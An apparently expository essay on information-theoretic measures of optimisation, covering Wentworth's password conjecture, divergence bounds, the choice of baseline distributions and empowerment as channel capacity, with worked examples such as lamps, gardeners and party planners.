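| Digits of the password seen | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000000009 |
| 10 | 0.0000009 |
| 20 | 0.0009 |
| 30 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 977 |
| 49 | 500,000 |
| 50 | 1,000,000 |

The first 30 digits together are worth less than one bit of control, and the last digit alone is worth half a million.

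### The most that one bit can add

Wentworth then asked for the upper limit. He guessed that one observed bit can roughly double the capacity, with a small extra term for cases such as the exclusive-or, where the capacity starts at zero. Halberstadt thought tripling was a definite maximum if the optimiser could reliably send anything without the observation. It could send one message for each value of the bit, plus a third to show which was which. Since the third message has to convey only one bit, he put the tighter limit at double the capacity plus the capacity needed to send that bit.

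Other readers doubted that there was any limit. One described a hash function, which mixes its input so thoroughly that someone who knows all but the last bit of the input knows nothing about the output. Learning that bit makes the whole output predictable. Halberstadt replied that an optimiser missing one bit can still prepare an action for each of the bit's two possible values.

Neither Wentworth nor Halberstadt gave a proof, but Halberstadt's reply leads to one. Let a blind optimiser toss a coin to guess the missing bit, and then act as the best sighted optimiser would if it had observed that value. The guess is right half the time. Someone who saw the outcome and also knew the true bit would therefore learn at least half of C_sighted about the action, on average. Without the true bit, that person would learn at most 1 bit less. So C_blind is at least ½ C_sighted − 1, which means

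C_sighted ≤ 2 C_blind + 2

Wentworth's guess was therefore right to within 2 bits. The same argument applies to each later bit if we treat the optimiser's existing policy as its action. After n observed bits, the capacity is at most 2ⁿ (C_blind + 2) − 2. The gain from one bit has no fixed limit, because C_blind can be arbitrarily large, but one bit cannot turn a tiny capacity into an enormous one.

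An optimiser's capacity can grow exponentially with the number of bits it observes. If the message behind the 50-bit password were 2⁵⁰ bits long, a blind optimiser would have a capacity of 1 bit, and one that knew the password would have a capacity of about 10¹⁵ bits.

### Does the world have to contain a lock?

In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, the LessWrong author dr s (2023) set out to disprove Wentworth's answer but ended up agreeing with it under certain conditions. The password example at first seemed to dr s something of a cheat, because a password has such power only if somebody has built a lock that responds to it. If the world generally worked this way, a short formula or a gesture could have enormous results, as in stories about magic.

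Another reader answered that a little knowledge can often have large effects in cases other than locks. Maxwell's equations make electronics possible, and knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, lets people produce huge amounts of fertiliser and explosives. dr s replied that these are facts about the laws of nature, whereas the conjecture was about the state of the world. Someone running the Haber process must also know that a particular tank holds a sufficiently pure ingredient, and such knowledge has to grow roughly in proportion to the output.

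To see what such leverage requires, dr s modelled the whole world as a string of N bits. The optimiser can set the bits in one region, knows the bits in another, and wants to write its goal into a third. A fixed program then changes the string in steps that are reversible, like the microscopic laws of physics.

A lock in this world needs a program that swaps two bits, b₃ and b₄, if two others, b₁ and b₂, match. It has to swap them because overwriting one with a copy of the other would destroy information. The program uses three Fredkin gates, each of which swaps two bits if a third is 1, and two "fuel" bits, f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 1. The first gate swaps the fuel bits if b₁ is 1, and the second swaps them if b₂ is 1. If b₁ and b₂ match, the fuel bits are swapped twice or not at all, so f₂ is still 1. The third gate then swaps b₃ and b₄ if f₂ is 1. Afterwards, the fuel bits depend on whether b₁ and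 b₂ matched, so the optimiser can't reuse them for a second comparison unless it knows whether they did.

The optimiser also has to know the program. In a world of a million bits, specifying the address of one bit takes 20 bits, so the three gates take 180 bits. A more powerful gate does the same job in one instruction with four addresses, which takes 80 bits, and it needs no fuel. Swapping 1,000 bits this way would take 80,000 bits of instructions if each swap were listed separately, but only about 90 if the program used a loop ("do this for the next 1,000 bits").

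One reader imagined stealing a rich player's account in an online game. The 40-bit login might give the thief a thousand bits of control, but only because the thief already knows how the game works, so the reader argued that this knowledge should count too. dr s agreed that the full, uncompressed rules always contain more bits than the control they make possible. But regular rules compress well, and the thief has never needed to read the game's source code. The laws of physics are extremely regular, so a short description of them can be useful in many places. dr s therefore doubted that any strict theorem would limit control by the total amount of knowledge.

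Another reader questioned the counting itself. A button that opens a hundred doors at once puts the world into a very specific state, but pressing it chooses between only two states. Goal information correctly gives the button 1 bit. The password example is different because the optimiser has a separate switch for each door, and entering the password makes all the switches work.

If some of the program is unknown, control also decays. When a fraction u of the steps are unknown and each might disturb any bit in the world, the number of relevant bits that the optimiser still knows after t steps is

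n(t) = n(0) e^(−ut/N)

In a world of a million bits where 1% of the steps are unknown, about 37% of the bits known at the start are still known after 100 million steps.

dr s suspected that locks would be rare in a world whose program was chosen at random, and left open whether they could arise spontaneously under natural laws. A short calculation supports the first suspicion for one simple kind of random world. Suppose the action and the observation completely determine the outcome. Someone who knows the action is then uncertain about the outcome only because of O, so H(Y|A) is at most H(O). This gives

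C_sighted − C_blind ≤ H(O) + [ max H(Y) when sighted − max H(Y) when blind ]

The conjecture can therefore fail only if a blind optimiser cannot spread its outcomes as widely as a sighted one. In the password example, a blind optimiser gets 0 almost every time, so its outcomes hardly vary. But if a table of outcomes is filled in at random, with far more actions than outcomes, a blind optimiser that acts at random will produce every outcome about equally often. The term in brackets is then nearly zero, and each observed bit adds at most about one bit of steering. Real physical laws are far from a random table, so this doesn't show how common locks are in nature.

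### A limit for the world as a whole

In the same exchange, Wentworth considered whether the conjecture might hold if one counted effects on everything at once. He had in mind an argument like Rolf Landauer's, that erasing a bit of memory produces at least a minimum amount of entropy, which explains why Maxwell's demon can't violate the second law of thermodynamics. Similarly, Wentworth suggested, a password might give an optimiser far more control over one part of the world but not over the world as a whole, including the optimiser itself. He couldn't see how to make this more than trivial, because if the world includes the optimiser, it includes the optimiser's policy, and the mutual information between the policy and the world is then just the entropy of the policy.

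In the reversible model, this idea gives a true bound, but the bound has the weakness that Wentworth feared. The final string determines the initial one, so it contains exactly as much information about the goal as the initial string did. The goal enters the initial string only through the action, so the whole world can hold at most as many bits of information about the goal as the action contains, which is 1,000,050 in the password example. This limit is the same whether or not the optimiser observes anything. An uninformed optimiser can reach it, because its rejected message and its wrong guess still exist somewhere. An optimiser that enters the right password loses 50 bits of effect on the world as a whole, since its guess can no longer depend on the goal, but gains about a million bits of effect on the part behind the lock.

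The model also places the optimiser outside the string and lets it set its action bits freely. A complete model would store the optimiser's mind and memory in the string too, and the program would then determine its actions like everything else.

A later article, *Do-Divergence*, proves a bound in Landauer's style that applies to any dynamics, reversible or not. One objection to Landauer's argument is that it assumes the second law in order to work out the cost of a bit. The new theorem needs only probability theory. It compares an optimiser with a blind copy that takes each action equally often:

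D( P(Y) ‖ P_blind(Y) ) ≤ I(A;O)

The proof uses the data-processing inequality in the same way as the bound for controllers with a goal. If Maxwell's demon sorts n molecules into the right half of a box, while its blind copy leaves each molecule equally likely to be in either half, the divergence is n bits. The demon's actions must therefore carry at least n bits of information about the molecules.

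For continuing control, Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026) also derived a lower bound, in *On the Information Required for Feedback Control*, on the rate at which a controller needs information to bring a noisy system to a chosen steady state. Neither this bound nor the one in *Do-Divergence* restores Wentworth's conjecture, because neither counts goal information. An optimiser that knows the password gains only about 50 bits when measured by its divergence from a blind copy.

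## How the two results about observation fit together

By Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, a controller can remove at most one extra bit of entropy for each bit it observes. In Wentworth's password example, observing 50 bits gives the controller about a million bits of control. Both results are correct and don't conflict, because they measure different things, and counting the bits at each layer shows how they are related.

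### An action that looks random

Wentworth's conjecture began with a much smaller example. A bit O is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The optimiser sees O and sets a bit A, and the outcome is their exclusive-or, Y = A ⊕ O, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. For the lamp with a push switch, O is whether the lamp starts on, A is whether the controller presses the switch, and Y is whether the lamp ends up on.

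Suppose the reference tosses a coin to decide whether to press the switch, without looking at the lamp. The lamp then ends up on half the time. The optimiser looks first and presses only if the lamp is on, so the lamp always ends up off, which is 1 bit of effect on the outcome. The lamp starts on half the time, so the optimiser also presses half the time. The presses therefore have the same distribution in both cases, and the KL divergence between the two distributions is zero. If the action were a valid first layer, the chain theorem would limit the effect on the lamp to 0 bits.

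The chain theorem assumes that each action leads to each outcome with the same probability under both distributions, so the action isn't a valid first layer here. After a press, the lamp is always off if the optimiser is acting, but it is off only half the time under the reference distribution.

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that two policies can have identical distributions of actions and still diverge when states and actions are compared together. The divergence between the actions alone is never larger than this joint divergence, and in the lamp example it is one bit smaller.

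### Counting the action and the observation together

Making the pair (A, O) the first layer fixes this. The optimiser's choice depends on the rest of the world only through O, so given A and O, everything later has the same probabilities under both distributions. The layer has to include what the optimiser observed, but it need not include the whole state of the world.

Let Q(a) be the probability of each action under a blind reference. The observation has the same distribution whether or not the optimiser acts, so under the reference the pair has probability Q(a)P(o). The logarithm of the ratio splits in two:

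log₂ [ P(a,o) / (Q(a) P(o)) ] = log₂ [ P(a) / Q(a) ] + log₂ [ P(a,o) / (P(a) P(o)) ]

Averaging under P gives

D(A, O) = D(A) + I(A;O)

and by the data-processing inequality, every later outcome satisfies

D(Y) ≤ D(A) + I(A;O)

This is a form of a standard identity. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) uses it to derive upper limits on channel capacity. For the lamp, D(A) is 0 and I(A;O) is 1, so the limit is 1 bit and the outcome reaches it.

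If the blind reference takes each action as often as the optimiser does, D(A) is zero and only I(A;O) is left. This is the bound from *Do-Divergence*, which uses a blind copy of the optimiser as the reference. The one-for-one rule holds in this case, so each bit that the action shares with the observation adds one bit to the limit.

### The size of the output as a ceiling

Observation usually changes how often the optimiser takes each action, so D(A) changes too. Suppose there are m possible actions and the reference chooses among them uniformly. Then D(A) is log₂ m − H(A), and I(A;O) is H(A) − H(A|O). Adding them gives

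D(A) + I(A;O) = log₂ m − H(A|O)

Since entropy is never negative, the total D(A) + I(A;O) is at most log₂ m, the size of the output channel in bits. An optimiser reaches this limit if its observation fully determines its action, or if it observes nothing and always takes the same action. Observation moves bits from D(A) to I(A;O) without raising the limit.

For example, suppose a party planner has to book either a hall or a garden, and it rains one day in five. The reference chooses by tossing a coin. A planner who always books the garden has a D(A) of 1 bit and an I(A;O) of 0. A planner who reads a perfect forecast and books the hall only for rainy days has a D(A) of 0.28 bits and an I(A;O) of 0.72 bits. The total is 1 bit for both planners, but they differ in how much they affect whether the venue suits the weather. The first planner's venue suits it 80% of the time, compared with 50% under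 the reference, an effect of only 0.28 bits. The second planner's venue always suits it, an effect of the full 1 bit.

The number of actions must count everything the optimiser can choose, including timing. A device that can send only a single beep, at any one of 1,024 moments, has a ceiling of 10 bits. If the reference is not uniform, the ceiling is −log₂ of the smallest reference probability of any action, which is higher than log₂ m and can be infinite.

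Goal information, the measure in Wentworth's conjecture, obeys the same ceiling. Tsur and colleagues describe a general limit on capacity: for any distribution T over the outputs, the capacity is at most the largest KL divergence from T that a single input can produce. In Wentworth's problem the inputs are policies, so

C_sighted ≤ max D( P(Y|π) ‖ T )

where the maximum is over all policies π. Let T be the distribution of outcomes when a blind reference chooses uniformly among the m actions. No policy can then have a divergence above log₂ m, so C_sighted can't be above log₂ m either.

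For the best choice of T, the limit on capacity becomes an equality, so the sighted capacity is the number of bits of optimisation that the best policy achieves against the least favourable reference.

### The password recounted

In the password example, the action is a million-bit message plus a 50-bit guess at the password, so the ceiling is 1,000,050 bits. Suppose the reference picks both at random, and the optimiser wants one particular message to arrive. The optimiser always sends that message, copies the password digits it can see, and always makes the same guess at the rest.

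| Digits seen | D(A) | I(A;O) | Total at the first layer | Bits of optimisation at the outcome | Goal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,050 | 0 | 1,000,050 | 0.0000000009 | 0.0000000009 |
| 49 | 1,000,001 | 49 | 1,000,050 | 500,024 | 500,000 |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 50 | 1,000,050 | 1,000,050 | 1,000,000 |

The last column is the capacity over all possible messages, and the others are for an optimiser with one fixed message.

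The total at the first layer is the same in every row. The uninformed optimiser's outputs are as far from random as they can be, but the lock turns almost every attempt into a 0. The reference also produces a 0 almost every time, so nearly all the bits are lost at the lock. An optimiser that knows the password loses none, because its chosen message is certain to arrive, whereas under the reference that message would arrive with probability 2⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁵⁰.

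In the last row, the outcome has 50 more bits of optimisation than of goal information. These 50 bits come from getting past the lock, which the optimiser does whatever its message is, so they carry no information about the goal. They are also the informed optimiser's advantage over its blind copy, and 50 bits is the largest advantage the one-for-one rule allows.

The example doesn't contradict the entropy theorem either. For a fixed message, the uninformed optimiser's outcome is almost always 0, and the informed optimiser's outcome is always the message. Both are almost perfectly predictable, and their entropies differ by less than a trillionth of a bit.

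The one-for-one rule limits how much an optimiser can differ from its blind copy, while the multiplying effect concerns how much of a fixed ceiling reaches a particular outcome. The effect is enormous in the password example because the lock leaves the blind optimiser with only a tiny fraction of its ceiling. If an optimiser's goal information is already half its ceiling, learning more can at most double it.

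For the same reason, the ceiling can limit capacity much more strictly than the rule that each observed bit roughly doubles it. In this example, after 50 observed bits, the doubling rule would allow a capacity of about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits, but the ceiling allows only 1,000,050.

### Acting and observing over many steps

Most optimisers act more than once, and what they see at each step depends partly on what they did before. The same method works if the layer is the whole history of actions and observations.

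Let hₜ be everything the optimiser has done and seen before its choice at step t. The optimiser takes action aₜ with probability π(aₜ|hₜ), and the reference takes it with probability ρ(aₜ|hₜ). Given the same past, the world produces each new observation with the same probabilities in both cases. The probability of a complete history is the product of all these factors. In the ratio between the optimised and reference distributions, the world's factors cancel:

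P(history) / Q(history) = ∏ π(aₜ|hₜ) / ρ(aₜ|hₜ)

Taking logarithms and averaging under P gives

D(history) = Σ E[ D( π(·|hₜ) ‖ ρ(·|hₜ) ) ]

The sum is over the steps, and E is the average over the situations that arise when the optimiser acts. The choices affect outcomes after the last step only through the history and the state of the world it leaves behind, so no such outcome can have more bits than this sum.

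The formula for D(history) is well known in reinforcement learning. An appendix to *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) derives it for linear systems with normally distributed noise, and *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a more general version. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues prove it in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) for settings that include conversations, where each action is a whole reply and the world's response is what the other person says next. They use the sum as a penalty during training to keep a program close to a reference policy. Their training feedback compares only the final states of two conversations. The data-processing inequality implies that the distribution of those final states can't diverge from the reference by more than the sum.

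In a two-step example, only one of four halls is large enough for a party. The reference picks a hall at random, while the planner always picks the large one, which adds 2 bits. Half the time the hall is free on the planned date, and there is nothing left to decide. Otherwise, there are eight other dates, and only one suits the guests. The reference picks a date at random, while the planner always picks the suitable one, which is 3 bits. Since the planner faces this second choice only half the time, the sum is 2 + ½ × 3, or 3.5 bits.

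Under the reference, the party takes place with probability ¼ × (½ + ½ × ⅛), or 9/64. The planner makes it certain, a change of log₂(64/9), or 2.83 bits. The other 0.67 bits are lost because you can't tell from the party taking place whether the planner had to change the date.

The limit requires the full sum of the divergences, but the training objective in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* discounts later steps, so each step's divergence counts for less than the one before. If the planner's second choice counted for half, the total would be 2 + ½ × 1.5, or 2.75 bits, less than the 2.83 bits that reach the party. A small discounted total therefore doesn't guarantee an equally small effect on the outcome.

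### Information that flows towards the actions

If the reference is blind, the sum over many steps splits in the same way as for one step:

D(history) = D(A₁, …, Aₙ) + I(O → A)

The last term is the directed information from the observations to the actions, a quantity that the information theorist James Massey defined in 1990:

I(O → A) = Σ I(O₁, …, Oₜ ; Aₜ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

At each step, directed information measures the information that the action shares with the observations so far, beyond what earlier actions already reveal. Tsur and colleagues also write it as a KL divergence between the actual distribution over histories and one in which the world responds as usual but the actions ignore the observations. The reference distribution is therefore a many-step blind copy.

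Suppose a controller makes sure the lamp is off every evening for 1,000 evenings, and each evening the lamp is equally likely to start on or off. The 1,000 presses and non-presses have the same distribution as fair coin tosses, so D(A₁, …, Aₙ) is zero, and the directed information is 1,000 bits.

Ordinary mutual information between the two sequences would be the wrong quantity because it also counts the influence of actions on later observations. If someone repeatedly presses one of two keys at random and sees each one appear on a screen before pressing the next, then after n presses the two sequences share n − 1 bits. None of this information helped the person choose a key, so the directed information from the screen to the presses is zero. Under Massey's conservation law, the mutual information equals the directed information from observations to actions plus the directed information from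 actions to later observations.

Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, showed how to calculate a closely related quantity one step at a time. Their agent remembers the previous state and action, so only what the new state adds counts as information. For each state and action, the total is the information used at the next step plus the average of the totals that follow. Expected reward has a recursion of the same form. Combining the two recursions let them look for the lowest rate of information at which an agent can still earn the highest reward.

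When observation and influence share a narrow interface, they also share its limited capacity. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) considers an interface whose record contains at most b bits and accounts for all the dependence between an agent's actions and its observations. By the conservation law, the directed informations in the two directions then add up to at most b. If b is 100 bits and the actions put 60 bits of influence into later observations, at most 40 bits of evidence can reach the actions. The agent's effect on any outcome can then exceed D(A₁, …, Aₙ) by at most 40 bits. The result doesn't apply if the agent can also learn about its surroundings by a route that the record leaves out.

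The output-size ceiling holds regardless of how observations arrive. If an optimiser makes n choices, each among m actions, and the reference makes each choice uniformly at random, every term in the sum is at most log₂ m, so the total is at most n log₂ m. Goal information has the same limit.

So in the online game, with random key-pressing as the reference, the ceiling is still 36 million bits for a player who watches the screen. Seeing an uncompressed high-definition frame doesn't raise it, even though one frame contains about 50 million bits, more than the player can send in the whole hour. The limit on max-divergence also stays the same, because random key-pressing is as likely to match the player's responses to the screen as to match a sequence chosen in advance.

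## Which baseline the steering is measured against

Every total so far depends on the reference distribution. The online player's limit of 36 million bits assumes that the keys would go up and down at random if the player were absent. But an absent player presses nothing, and tgbrooks argued that the chain theorem therefore lacks a useful baseline.

### The idle player

If the reference is a string of zeros, any key press has probability zero under it. The divergence is then infinite, so the theorem gives no finite bound.

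If the reference is a uniformly random choice among m outputs, the limit is finite, but it follows without the theorem, as in the online game. tgbrooks thought nobody needed mathematics to believe this. The objection is that the inequality, though it holds for every reference, is uninformative for the obvious ones.

The divergence can be infinite even when the effect is small. In another of tgbrooks's examples, a program compresses a file that contains a random English word. An "optimiser" replaces the word with the single character 0 before the program runs. The compressed file is at most a few bytes smaller, but the divergence is infinite because 0 is not an English word, so the reference never produces that file.

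Total variation stays finite with an idle baseline, but it gives a useful limit only for optimisers that are idle most of the time. If an optimiser does nothing on 90% of occasions, the total variation between its outputs and idleness is 0.1, so the optimiser can't change the probability of any later event by more than 10 percentage points. For an optimiser that always does something, the total variation is 1, which sets no limit.

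Wentworth answered that the theorem works with any reference, and that different references have different uses. He suggested uniformly random outputs, outputs that are independent of one another, the outputs of a neural network before training, and the first outputs a search tries. Comparing with the untrained network shows how much training changed, and comparing with the first attempts shows how much the search added. Another reader, kave, likened the problem to explaining where the probabilities in statistical mechanics come from, and thought it lay outside the scope of Wentworth's work. kave also suggested an "instinctual" player as a baseline between silence and random noise. A simple statistical model that predicts each key press from the previous few could approximate this player.

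### An observer who knows everything

Garrett Baker raised a related objection in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. He found it strange that a measure of optimisation should depend on someone's prior beliefs. If people write a search algorithm and know where it will end up, its answer doesn't surprise them, so they should apparently stop regarding it as an optimiser, and an observer who knew everything would never find one.

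Altair replied that Yudkowsky's score measures surprise on the assumption that no optimiser is present, not surprise relative to the observer's actual beliefs. An observer can calculate it without believing the assumption. Baker answered that this would be an odd way to define an atom. Altair then distinguished a measure from a definition, noting that we can use length to measure how much of an object there is without defining the object by its length. For Altair, optimisation is the movement of a system's state up an ordering, and the score measures only how much of it took place.

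Another participant quantified this reply. Suppose a room has a 1/2,048 chance of being tidy without a tidying robot, and the robot always tidies it. The robot then has 11 bits of effect, none of which come from uncertainty about the robot. If the owner becomes more certain that the room would have stayed untidy, say at odds of a million to one, the effect rises to about 20 bits. Anyone who dislikes talk of imaginary worlds can instead set up the same messy room twice and put the robot in it only once.

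The robot example refutes Baker's conclusion, but it also shows that complete knowledge causes a different problem. An observer who knew every detail of both rooms would give each result a probability of 0 or 1. The divergence would then be zero if the robot made no difference to the result and infinite if it did. The experiment gives a number in between only if something varies between trials, such as how messy the room is at the start or who else comes in. The 11-bit figure therefore depends on which details the experimenter holds fixed. One critic in the same discussion concluded that finding the right default distribution is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, but a measure of optimisation can reflect this only if the baseline already accounts for the difference.

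In a later comment, Altair defended ordinary judgements about baselines. One can judge a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would do in the same situation and measuring the difference. Abram Demski, another researcher on agency, doubted that mathematics could capture this. He argued, in a reply that appears in *All of Alex_Altair's Comments + Replies*, that one can't remove an agent from a situation without first having some way to detect agents.

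Demski discussed an example of Yudkowsky's, in which Yudkowsky is a passenger and can't predict which route his friend will take to the airport. The baseline should be a driver who turns at random. But if we sampled routes from the passenger's beliefs, the turns would look random and the car would still reach the airport every time, because the passenger believes the driver is competent. To get the baseline, the passenger has to forget that the driver has a destination but remember everything about the roads.

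Altair's alternative was to compare what happened with an average over every possible course of events, which avoids having to identify the agent and remove it. The average would include the optimiser's own behaviour but give it little weight. Averaging still requires a probability for each course of events. Altair accepted that and concluded that optimisation has meaning only relative to some other expectation.

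### A gardener and three baselines

A small example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose a gardener can water a seed or leave it dry. A watered seed sprouts half the time, and a dry one never sprouts. The table gives the bits of optimisation for whether the seed sprouts.

| Baseline | Chance of sprouting under the baseline | Gardener always waters (bits) | Gardener never waters (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
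| Idle: never waters | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| Uniform: tosses a coin | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Imitative: waters nine times in ten, like a typical gardener | 0.45 | 0.007 | 0.86 |

For example, the figure for watering with the uniform baseline is

½ log₂(0.5/0.25) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) ≈ 0.21

Even which gardener has the larger effect depends on the baseline. Only the gardener who waters has any effect compared with an idle gardener. But compared with a typical gardener, the one who waters has almost no effect, and the one who does nothing has about 120 times as much. Both answers are valid, because the idle baseline measures whether hiring a gardener makes a difference and the imitative baseline measures whether this gardener is unusual.

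Replacing the zero in the idle baseline with a small probability makes the divergence finite but not meaningful, because most of the total then comes from a guess about how small that probability is. If the idle gardener waters by accident one time in a million, always watering has 9.5 bits of effect. If the accident happens one time in a billion, it has 14.5 bits.

### The baseline that makes the largest effect smallest

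One option is to use the reference that makes the largest divergence of any action's outcome from it as small as possible. This does not require deciding what would have happened without the optimiser.

For the gardener, the largest divergence is infinite with the idle baseline, 0.42 bits with the uniform one and 0.86 bits with the imitative one. Making the seed less likely to sprout under the reference increases the effect of watering, and making it more likely to sprout increases the effect of leaving it dry. The best reference balances the two. It waters two times in five, so the seed sprouts one time in five:

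- always watering: ½ log₂(0.5/0.2) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.32 bits
- never watering: log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 bits

This number is also the capacity of the channel from the gardener's action to the seed. If K(y|a) is the probability of outcome y after action a, and T is a reference distribution over outcomes, then

min over T of [ max over a of D( K(·|a) ‖ T ) ] = max I(A;Y) = C

Van Erven and Harremoës credit this result to Gallager and Ryabko. It is also useful in statistics, where T is a forecast that someone must make before knowing which of several hypotheses is true. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) uses the result to show that the smallest error a learner can guarantee in the worst case equals a channel capacity.

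The proof compares the largest divergence with an average. Let w be any set of weights on the actions, and let P_w be the distribution of outcomes when the optimiser chooses actions with those weights. Then for every reference T,

Σ w(a) D( K(·|a) ‖ T ) = I(A;Y) + D( P_w ‖ T )

1. The largest divergence is at least the average on the left, and the last term is never negative. The largest divergence is therefore at least I(A;Y) for every choice of weights, and so at least C.
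2. Now choose the weights that achieve the capacity, and let T be the resulting P_w. The last term is zero, so the average divergence is exactly C.
3. Suppose some action had a divergence greater than C. Moving a small weight ε to that action would raise the average in proportion to ε, while the last term would grow only in proportion to ε². The mutual information would then exceed C, which is impossible. So no action has a divergence greater than C.

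The optimiser could produce this reference itself, for example by watering two times in five, so the chain theorem applies to it. Mixing actions at random can't give a larger divergence than the best single action, so C limits the divergence of every blind policy. For an optimiser that observes its surroundings, C is the sighted capacity.

The theorem also partly justifies using random key-pressing as the baseline. If the outcome of interest is the output itself, the channel copies its input, so the best reference is uniform and the capacity is log₂ m. Random key-pressing is therefore the balanced reference for the keys, though not usually for the events they cause.

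Capacity can give a finite limit for the idle baseline. The outcomes of idling and of any other action both lie within C of the same reference. By Pinsker's inequality, each can differ from the reference by at most √(C/2) in the probability of any event, with C in nats, so they can differ from each other by at most twice that. For the gardener, this limit is 67 percentage points, and the true difference is 50. With a capacity of 0.01 bits, no action could change any event's probability by more than about 12 percentage points compared with doing nothing. This answers tgbrooks's objection for weak channels, but for capacities above about 0.7 bits the formula exceeds 1 and sets no limit.

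Van Erven and Harremoës show that a matching theorem holds for Rényi divergences of every order, including max-divergence. In that case the calculation is short. If no action makes any outcome more than 2ᴮ times as likely as it is under T, then T(y) must be at least 2⁻ᴮ times the largest K(y|a) for each outcome y. Adding this up over all outcomes gives

2ᴮ ≥ Σ max K(y|a)

where each maximum is over the actions. For the gardener the sum is ½ + 1, or 1.5. A reference that waters two times in three reaches this limit, so no policy can make sprouting, or failing to sprout, more than 1.5 times as likely as it is under that reference.

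### Empowerment

Researchers who study how agents can act without being given a task already had a name for this capacity. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, defines it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations:

E = max I(A;O)

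where the maximum is over the probabilities of the actions. Here O is what the agent observes after acting, not before. An agent with high empowerment can bring about many different results and knows which action leads to which. When each action has one certain result, empowerment is simply log₂ of the number of results the agent can reach, as Csaky notes.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves the connection with the minimax reference for agents that act over many steps and respond to what they see. Each behaviour gives the agent a distribution over the states it will visit, and together these distributions form a region. Empowerment is the radius of that region, measured in KL divergence from the best central distribution. Every behaviour the agent uses to achieve the capacity has a distribution exactly that far from the centre, as do both of the gardener's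 actions.

The centre of the region depends on what the agent can do as well as on where it is. In one experiment, an agent starts in a hallway and can pick up a key that unlocks more of a grid. An agent that seeks high-empowerment states fetches the key first, then goes to the middle of the room, where it has the most distinguishable futures. Without the key, the agent has fewer options at the physical centre of the grid.

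Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give a limit for agents that observe the results of their actions as they go. They define empowerment over T steps as the largest possible directed information from a person's actions to the states that follow. If the person has m actions at each step, empowerment is at most T log₂ m, the same as the output-size ceiling on the bits of a whole history.

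### What an agent could do and what it did

Capacity describes an agent's options, whether or not the agent ever uses them. Ji and colleagues compare a hiker who stays on a mountain peak, from which many trails lead down, with one who chooses a trail and descends. The first has high "potential" empowerment. "Effective" empowerment is the mutual information between the agent's choice and its future when the agent behaves in a particular way. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a similar quantity "on-policy empowerment". *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes between the control an environment permits in principle, the control an agent believes it has, and the control it really has. An agent with preferences does not choose freely among all its actions, so its true empowerment is smaller.

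Mutual information doesn't fully capture what an agent did either. If a gardener always waters, the action never varies, so it shares no information with the outcome, even though the seed would never have sprouted without it. Measuring the effect of a fixed habit again requires a reference. Measured against the minimax reference, always watering scores 0.32 bits, but so does never watering, while watering two times in five scores zero. If the reference is random key-pressing, an absent player who sends only zeros for an hour likewise differs from it by the full 36 million bits. The minimax reference avoids any assumption about what would have happened without the optimiser, but it treats doing nothing as one choice among the rest.

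Calculating the capacity also requires a list of available actions. If the gardener has a heat lamp under which every seed sprouts, the capacity rises from 0.32 bits to 1 bit, even if the gardener never uses the lamp. This dependence on available actions helps when comparing a person with a rock, because a rock can do only one thing and so has zero capacity. But when nobody knows what a system could have done, the list of actions is as debatable as the baseline was.

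An agent may use its capacity on things that don't matter. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study a machine that assists a person whose goal it doesn't know. They define goal revelation as the mutual information between the person's goal and the resulting course of events. It resembles Wentworth's goal information but uses the person's actual behaviour instead of the best possible policy. Goal revelation can't exceed the directed information that the person's actions produce, which in turn can't exceed empowerment. Their measure of how reliably the person achieves goals sets a lower limit on goal revelation.

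Each of these quantities can be large while the next one down is zero. An assistant that maximises empowerment might prefer a control panel with 20 switches for irrelevant lights, worth 20 bits, to one with three switches that cover everything the person could want. High goal revelation doesn't guarantee success either. If a vending machine has eight buttons and each delivers the next button's drink, an observer who knows the wiring can tell from the drink what the customer wanted. That is 3 bits of goal revelation, but no customer gets the right drink. In simulations of random environments with a single step, the measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

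Capacity also ignores how different the outcomes are. An agent that can place an object in any of 1,000 distinguishable positions within a millimetre has about 10 bits, the same as an agent that can send it to any of 1,000 cities. Ji and colleagues proved that with finitely many states, empowerment guarantees some ability to earn a reward announced later, provided the reward is equally likely to favour any state. In continuous spaces, they found that empowerment can grow without limit while all the reachable outcomes stay within an arbitrarily small region. The agent then gains almost nothing from choosing among those outcomes if the reward changes gradually across the space.

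## Whether a few bits can have large consequences

Bits of optimisation measure how far the probabilities of outcomes move, but not how much those outcomes matter. One of Wentworth's readers gave the example of someone who sends a few lines of code to a remote server, starting a superintelligence that reshapes every part of the world. The reader noted that the sender has applied fairly little optimisation, because the probability of typing those lines by chance isn't that small.

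### A few lines of code

Suppose the code is 200 characters long, and the reference picks each character at random from a set of 64. The sender then has 1,200 bits of effect on the message. The player in the online game can send that many bits in about an eighth of a second. By the chain theorem, the sender can't have more than 1,200 bits of effect on anything that follows. The reshaped world has a probability of at least 2⁻¹²⁰⁰ under the reference, though it may look far less likely. A random typist would produce the same code with probability 2⁻¹²⁰⁰, and the same world would follow, because the server, its power supply and everything else the program uses are present under the reference too.

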